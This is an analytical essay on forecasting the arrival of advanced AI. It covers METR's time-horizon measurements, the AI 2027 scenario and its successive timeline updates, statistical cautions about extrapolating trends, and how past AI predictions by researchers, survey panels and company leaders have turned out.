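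The median for the stronger version fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to figures from Grace and colleagues. The 2031 date is some 26 years earlier than the LEAP experts' even-odds date, even though the model car makes this test harder in one respect. Much of the difference may come from who takes part. The institute recruits its panelists, whereas Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to follow a question about it.

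Metaculus users can also see the current median before they enter their own forecast. This helps when others know something they don't, but it encourages herding. People move towards the group's answer, and the group then appears more certain than its evidence justifies. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey can't herd in this way because they don't see each other's answers, though their answers may still be similar because they read the same news and talk to the same colleagues.

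Large groups often forecast well because individual errors cancel out. If one person guesses ten years too early and another ten years too late, their average is right. Shared errors don't cancel. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of r, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 1,000 forecasters and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two, and adding another million forecasters would not help.

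In 2023 the Metaculus median was 2039, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave 2043, and the AI Impacts survey gave 2047. These dates are much closer to each other than the survey's dates for tasks and jobs are. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups had worked independently, because all three had just seen ChatGPT released and many of the forecasters had probably read the earlier forecasts.

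## 2027: a date from the length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models and records the longest tasks they can finish, measured by the working time a skilled person would need. The best public models could finish tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The best-known forecast for 2027 extended an early version of this trend and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

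### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, lasting from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores every answer.

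To measure task length, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed their attempts. It used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

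chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter for the models in the 2025 study. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 27-hour horizon would have these chances:

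| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 17% |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 2% |

The first row and the last two are especially rough. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

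The people in the comparison are also newcomers to each task. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it to fix problems. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 27-hour task would take an experienced insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

### From 27 hours to a work year

The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for a longer horizon is

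doubling time × log₂(target/27)

A work month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times the present horizon of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A work year is 74 times the horizon, or 6.2 doublings. The table also gives the wait at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, and the wait for 80 percent reliability, where the present horizon is 5.4 hours.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
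|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year, 50% success | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Work month, 80% success | 18 months (spring 2028) | 35 months (autumn 2029) |
| Work year, 80% success | 31 months (mid-2029) | 60 months (late 2031) |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected AI to become able to finish tasks that take a person a month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The length of tasks AI can finish has since grown so much that, even if it went back to doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks at the very start of that range.

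The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more were timed with people doing them, so the times for the longest tasks were mostly estimates.

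Early in 2026 the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and companies could not keep raising its share of their computing power forever. The argument is sensible, but growth had not slowed by November. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

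Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would shift the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

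It is harder to know whether the next doublings will be as easy as the last. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take between a day and a year could include another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one.

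### How AI 2027 reached its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by about the end of 2027. It has two endings: in one the companies slow down, and in the other they keep racing. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, and supported it with separate forecasts of each stage.

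The first big milestone is the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines it as a system that would let a company run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, using 5 percent of its computing power. On average, each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The scenario puts this milestone in March 2027.

The forecasters reached the date in two ways. In one, they extended the trend in time horizons, assuming it would keep speeding up. In the other, they started from the date when AI would master a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, then added time for each gap between those tasks and a real engineering job, such as working with huge codebases or without quick feedback. They shortened these times to allow for help from AI.

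They treated the later milestones in the same way. Suppose people without AI would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. These round figures are close to the forecast's own. If the speed rises by a steady percentage with each step of progress, the gap takes

(4/ln 5) × (1/5 − 1/25) ≈ 0.4 years

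or about five months, which leads from March to August 2027. A further gap of 19 years, with the speed-up rising from 25 to 250, takes less than four months. This is how decades of research fit into a single year. If the speed-ups are only half as large, both gaps take twice as long, and in April 2025 the forecasters had no good measurements of how much AI was speeding up research.

The year in the title was the authors' most likely year, not their median. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. Alexander and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as the "80th percentile"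 for speed, which leaves about a 20 percent chance that events move faster.

Many readers missed this. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

### Later, then earlier

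By then the forecasters had pushed their dates back and were focusing on the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is easier to recognise than a superhuman coder because it is defined by a choice a company could face.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
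|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates came from a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The dates moved mostly because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, not because AI progress had been disappointing. The post also includes cruder methods, one of which extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies. They were earning about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

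Three months later, both medians were well over a year earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to a faster trend on METR's revised tasks and to new models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, that had kept up with it. The forecasters had assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months, and Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasts with him, estimated four and a half.

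Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brought the date about six months closer. The change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which can't be determined by measuring horizons.

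Between these updates, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75 percent.

The scenario begins in April 2025 and has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this stage would take place 32 to 51 months after the start, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The two graders expected somewhat later dates before allowing for AI's help with research, because computing power and the number of researchers would probably grow more slowly.

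The percentage depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They preferred to average over categories, but in February a simple average of the individual predictions would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. They were also grading their own scenario, although they published their method and reported that events were behind schedule.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' dates slightly earlier and added another method. It measures how many times as fast programmers work with AI and subtracts one, so a speed-up of 1.5 counts as 0.5. If that number doubles repeatedly, the speed-up goes from 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5. The forecasters extend this growth until the speed-up reaches the level they expect from an automated coder.

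### The November 2026 forecast

The largest change came three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

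Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

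Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario. This is consistent with the grade of 75 percent, which covered many other predictions, but it concerns the feedback loop on which everything after the superhuman coder depends.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods:

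| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. Most use recent data from Anthropic, whose staff may overstate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's recent acceleration turned out to be temporary, several of the estimates would move later together.

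The forecasters got the February date by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound. But a result that was very unlikely under the model may mean the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that matched are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusions. They also published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

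### The shape of the curve

Critics of *AI 2027* objected in 2025 that the assumed curve did much of the work. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 36 months, however large n is. The horizon becomes infinite in November 2029, much as von Foerster's population did in November 2026. The starting point hardly matters with a curve like this.

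| Horizon today | Wait for a work year, constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 months | 17 months |
| 1 minute | 61 months | 30 months |

Even if today's best AI could manage only one-minute tasks, a forecaster using this curve would expect it to finish a year's work within two and a half years, so readers can infer little from such a forecast about how capable AI is now.

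The forecasters argued that some acceleration is plausible because people have no obvious maximum task length. An AI that matched people at everything would therefore have no finite horizon either, and steady doubling never produces an infinite one. This is a fair argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has since shortened, which could be the start of continuing acceleration or a single jump caused by new training methods.

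By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had largely accepted the problem. They wrote that the choice of curve could lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They had looked for other methods for these reasons. Their new method extrapolates the growth in programmers' speed-up, but it has to do so well beyond anything observed, so it still needs an assumed curve.

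### Tidy tasks and real research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most have answers that software can check, but real research often has neither. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, although performance on those tasks was improving at a similar rate. If that continues, the messiness of real research would make the forecast dates later without changing the rate of improvement.

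The November update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best.

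The horizon can vary greatly with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times as long for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as it is for METR's tasks. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as for METR's. A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have a horizon of about 540 hours on the easily checked tasks and 9 to 14 hours on the tasks inside AI companies.

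Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he puts their internal horizons at 80 percent success at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These are 133 and 177 times shorter than the 26.7-hour horizon he reconstructed from a broader index of AI capabilities.

Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's 27 hours is for 50 percent success, and the usual ratio would make the 80 percent horizon about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But even a factor of 27 is nearly five doublings, or 17 months at the current pace. A more serious problem for the 2027 date is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew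 much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay will keep growing.

A superhuman AI researcher must also have good ideas of its own. A 1.7-fold speed-up does not show that AI has them, because AI can make research much faster by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas. A company in that position still needs its researchers, but the 2027 forecast requires AI to replace them within about a year.

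### What outsiders can check

The most important evidence for the November forecast is not public. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but had the right to remove confidential information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers make faster progress. METR listed the important omissions, shared its main conclusions freely, and acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, as Karnofsky's readers had to rely on his in 2016, though METR is not part of the company it was assessing.

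Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report clearly shows that AI is closer to automating AI research than he had believed, but is only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. More capable AI does more research, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage could slow research later even though it has not done so yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Davidson counts this in favour of an intelligence explosion, but still considers one "far from inevitable".

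Finally, Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. If that happened, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody would learn whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown.

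## How past AI forecasts turned out

The first AI researchers expected human-level machines far too soon, and most of the dates they predicted passed decades ago. Since about 2022, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI's test scores, the difficulty of the mathematics it can solve and the revenue it brings in. Company leaders are the main exception, because many of their predicted dates have still been too early.

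### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts in their original context, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline had passed by 1985.

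Simon expected people to still have jobs in 1985, because firms would use machines where their advantage was greatest. If a machine is ten times as fast as a clerk at accounts but only twice as fast as a labourer at digging, a firm with few machines will use them for accounts and keep people digging. Simon thought people would keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant full human-level AI. This context makes the economic forecast more sensible, but the technical claim was still badly wrong, because machines in 1985 could not do "any work" a person could. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match.

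I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone built one within a century. That gave a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come before 2000. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

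The most famous forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, though he may never have made it. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Brad Darrach, who wrote it, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot that was his subject. He claimed the robot could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's developers, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

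Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981, so he may not have thought this in 1970. But the evidence of early optimism does not depend on the magazine, because Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

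Other computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and America, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. Well over half gave dates that had passed by 2022, but the largest group, those who expected it to take more than 50 years, may still be right.

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some pioneers had hoped that a program that mastered chess would reveal how intelligence works in general, and that science would soon explain human thought. When neither happened, most researchers became careful. Companies invested heavily in AI again in the 1980s, but mainly in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual dates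 for human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. People who complain that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s are therefore wrong about the 1970s and 1980s.

### Ninety-five predictions

Critics also say that forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using 95 dated predictions made since 1950. In separate work, Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's forecasts.

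Predictions come in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year with a 50 percent chance, or the median if several experts had answered. If someone gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. Some statements are hard to convert. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but taking the middle of a range can put their predictions 50 years apart.

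About a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to other people. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting AI.

Armstrong and Sotala made a mistake in comparing expert and non-expert predictions, which Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Their published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The column that matched the paper's numbers recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had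 made them. His "AGI researchers" group consists of people working specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead were most common among the people keenest on the subject, while half of the outsiders' predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, so the exact percentages mean little. Ten years after Grace published the correction, Sarma and colleagues quoted the original finding about experts without mentioning that it had been corrected.

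AI Impacts also cut the 95 predictions to 65, mostly by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person. In this smaller set, all six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. The probability of all six falling below the median by chance is one in 64. This result fits Muehlhauser's view that the early optimism was unusual.

The data can't show that forecasters always put AI twenty years away, because people made most of the predictions within two decades of each other. Forecasters can also keep predicting the same wait without being biased. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year will give even odds of it arriving within 20 years, however long they have already waited. Anyone who said in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2028 to 2037, which many forecasters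 now find reasonable or even late.

The writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. He called this bias the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17 percent would fall in a ten-year window. If the law were true, older people would also expect a shorter wait, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

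There is better evidence that published predictions come from an unusual set of people. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to share them. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews by one blogger.

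### Too slow since 2022

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned that prophecies are often "far too conservative". He wrote that people tend to extend trends in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially.

Until about 2022, forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong in both directions. Asterisk compared the milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened by 2023. AI had written simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than the researchers expected. They had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as people in 2021, but it still could not do so by 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 forecasting questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper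 reported that language models then improved so quickly in 2022 and 2023 that they surprised most experts.

In a survey by the website AI Digest at the end of 2024, half of the 421 forecasters who responded expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most were early in their careers. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
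|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
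| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's forecasts were fairly accurate on most of the tests, though the FrontierMath result overstates how well respondents predicted progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24 percent on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher numbers.

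The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The same expected growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure explains about half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

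The survey also asked whether three dangers would reach a higher level on OpenAI's risk scale during 2025. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cyberattacks, 65 percent for models acting on their own and 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three dangers reached a higher level. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but these forecasters predicted test scores better than they predicted what AI would make possible outside the tests.

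Broader groups of forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot. But Todd gives a higher figure of 53 percent for the end of 2025.

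Todd also graded the forecasts he made as a member of that panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most panelists predicted lower scores. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

He thinks one of his mistakes was to treat test scores as if they rose by a steady number of percentage points. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. A convenient way to allow for this is to use odds, the number of problems solved for each one not solved. A score of 2 percent gives odds of 0.02, and 40.7 percent gives odds of 0.69, so the odds on FrontierMath grew about 34-fold in a year. Nine more months at the same pace multiply them by

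34^0.75 ≈ 14

which gives odds of 9.6, or a score of about 90 percent. Adding percentage points at the earlier rate gives only 70 percent. The first method comes much closer to the actual 94 percent, although it is easy to choose the right curve afterwards.

The panel's forecasts for time horizons and revenue were also too low. Most panelists expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looks about right. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may be too high.

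Even people who expected a great deal from AI could be too cautious. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

### 2054 for a famous mathematical problem

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other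 important open problems.

The researchers' date therefore looks about 28 years too late. A median of 2054 leaves room for earlier dates, but probably not enough. If a researcher's belief about the wait had followed the lognormal curve, with a median of 30 years and a sigma of 1, they would have given only a 0.2 percent chance of success within 21 months. With a much wider sigma of 1.5, the chance would have been 3 percent.

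Other groups expected an answer sooner, but few expected one by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard exercises with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a 26 percent chance of a date before 2030. The question requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Reviewing a long proof can take years, so the forecast partly depended on how quickly mathematicians would check it.

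Armstrong and Sotala explained in 2012 why such dates are hard to choose. People are fairly good at predicting "grind", work that gets done if enough people spend enough time on it. They are much worse at predicting insight, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. AI seems to have made some of this insight more like grind, because a company can run many attempts at a proof and check the results. Forecasters who thought of proofs as rare strokes of genius had no trend on which to base a prediction.

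One bold forecast missed but came much closer than the surveys. In 2024 a commentator gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did, but AI seems to have solved one within nine months of the deadline. Counting only hits and misses would give this forecast no credit, even though it was much more informative than "about 2054".

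### Small effects on growth and jobs

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Todd predicted in March 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Danish research cited by Sarma and colleagues found that AI had hardly affected the labour market by early 2024.

Several things may explain why such capable systems have changed so little. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish their work when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, but the trial shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Firms may also have to reorganise before they see the benefits, and measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern a "productivity J-curve".

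AI use is growing somewhat faster than expected. Most panelists thought it would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. AI may also be starting to affect young workers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with up to a year of experience made up about 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2025, down from 15 percent in 2023. Some panelists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

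Some people who expect AGI soon also made the accurate forecasts about growth and jobs, so those forecasts do not show that AGI is far away. The researcher Matthew Barnett, for example, predicted in 2025 that American economic growth would not exceed 15 percent in any year up to 2029, but he also expected the *AI 2027* scenario to look roughly correct until then. If AI companies automate their own research first, the economy could look normal until shortly before it changes.

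### What company leaders promised

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one of those, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. The fourth came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

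In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata also judged that most of the claims she had collected about 2025 were too optimistic. The table combines both sets of grades with leaders' claims that have later deadlines.

| Who | Claim | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed |
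| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | World-class AI mathematicians | About mid-2026 | Came true within a few months of the deadline |
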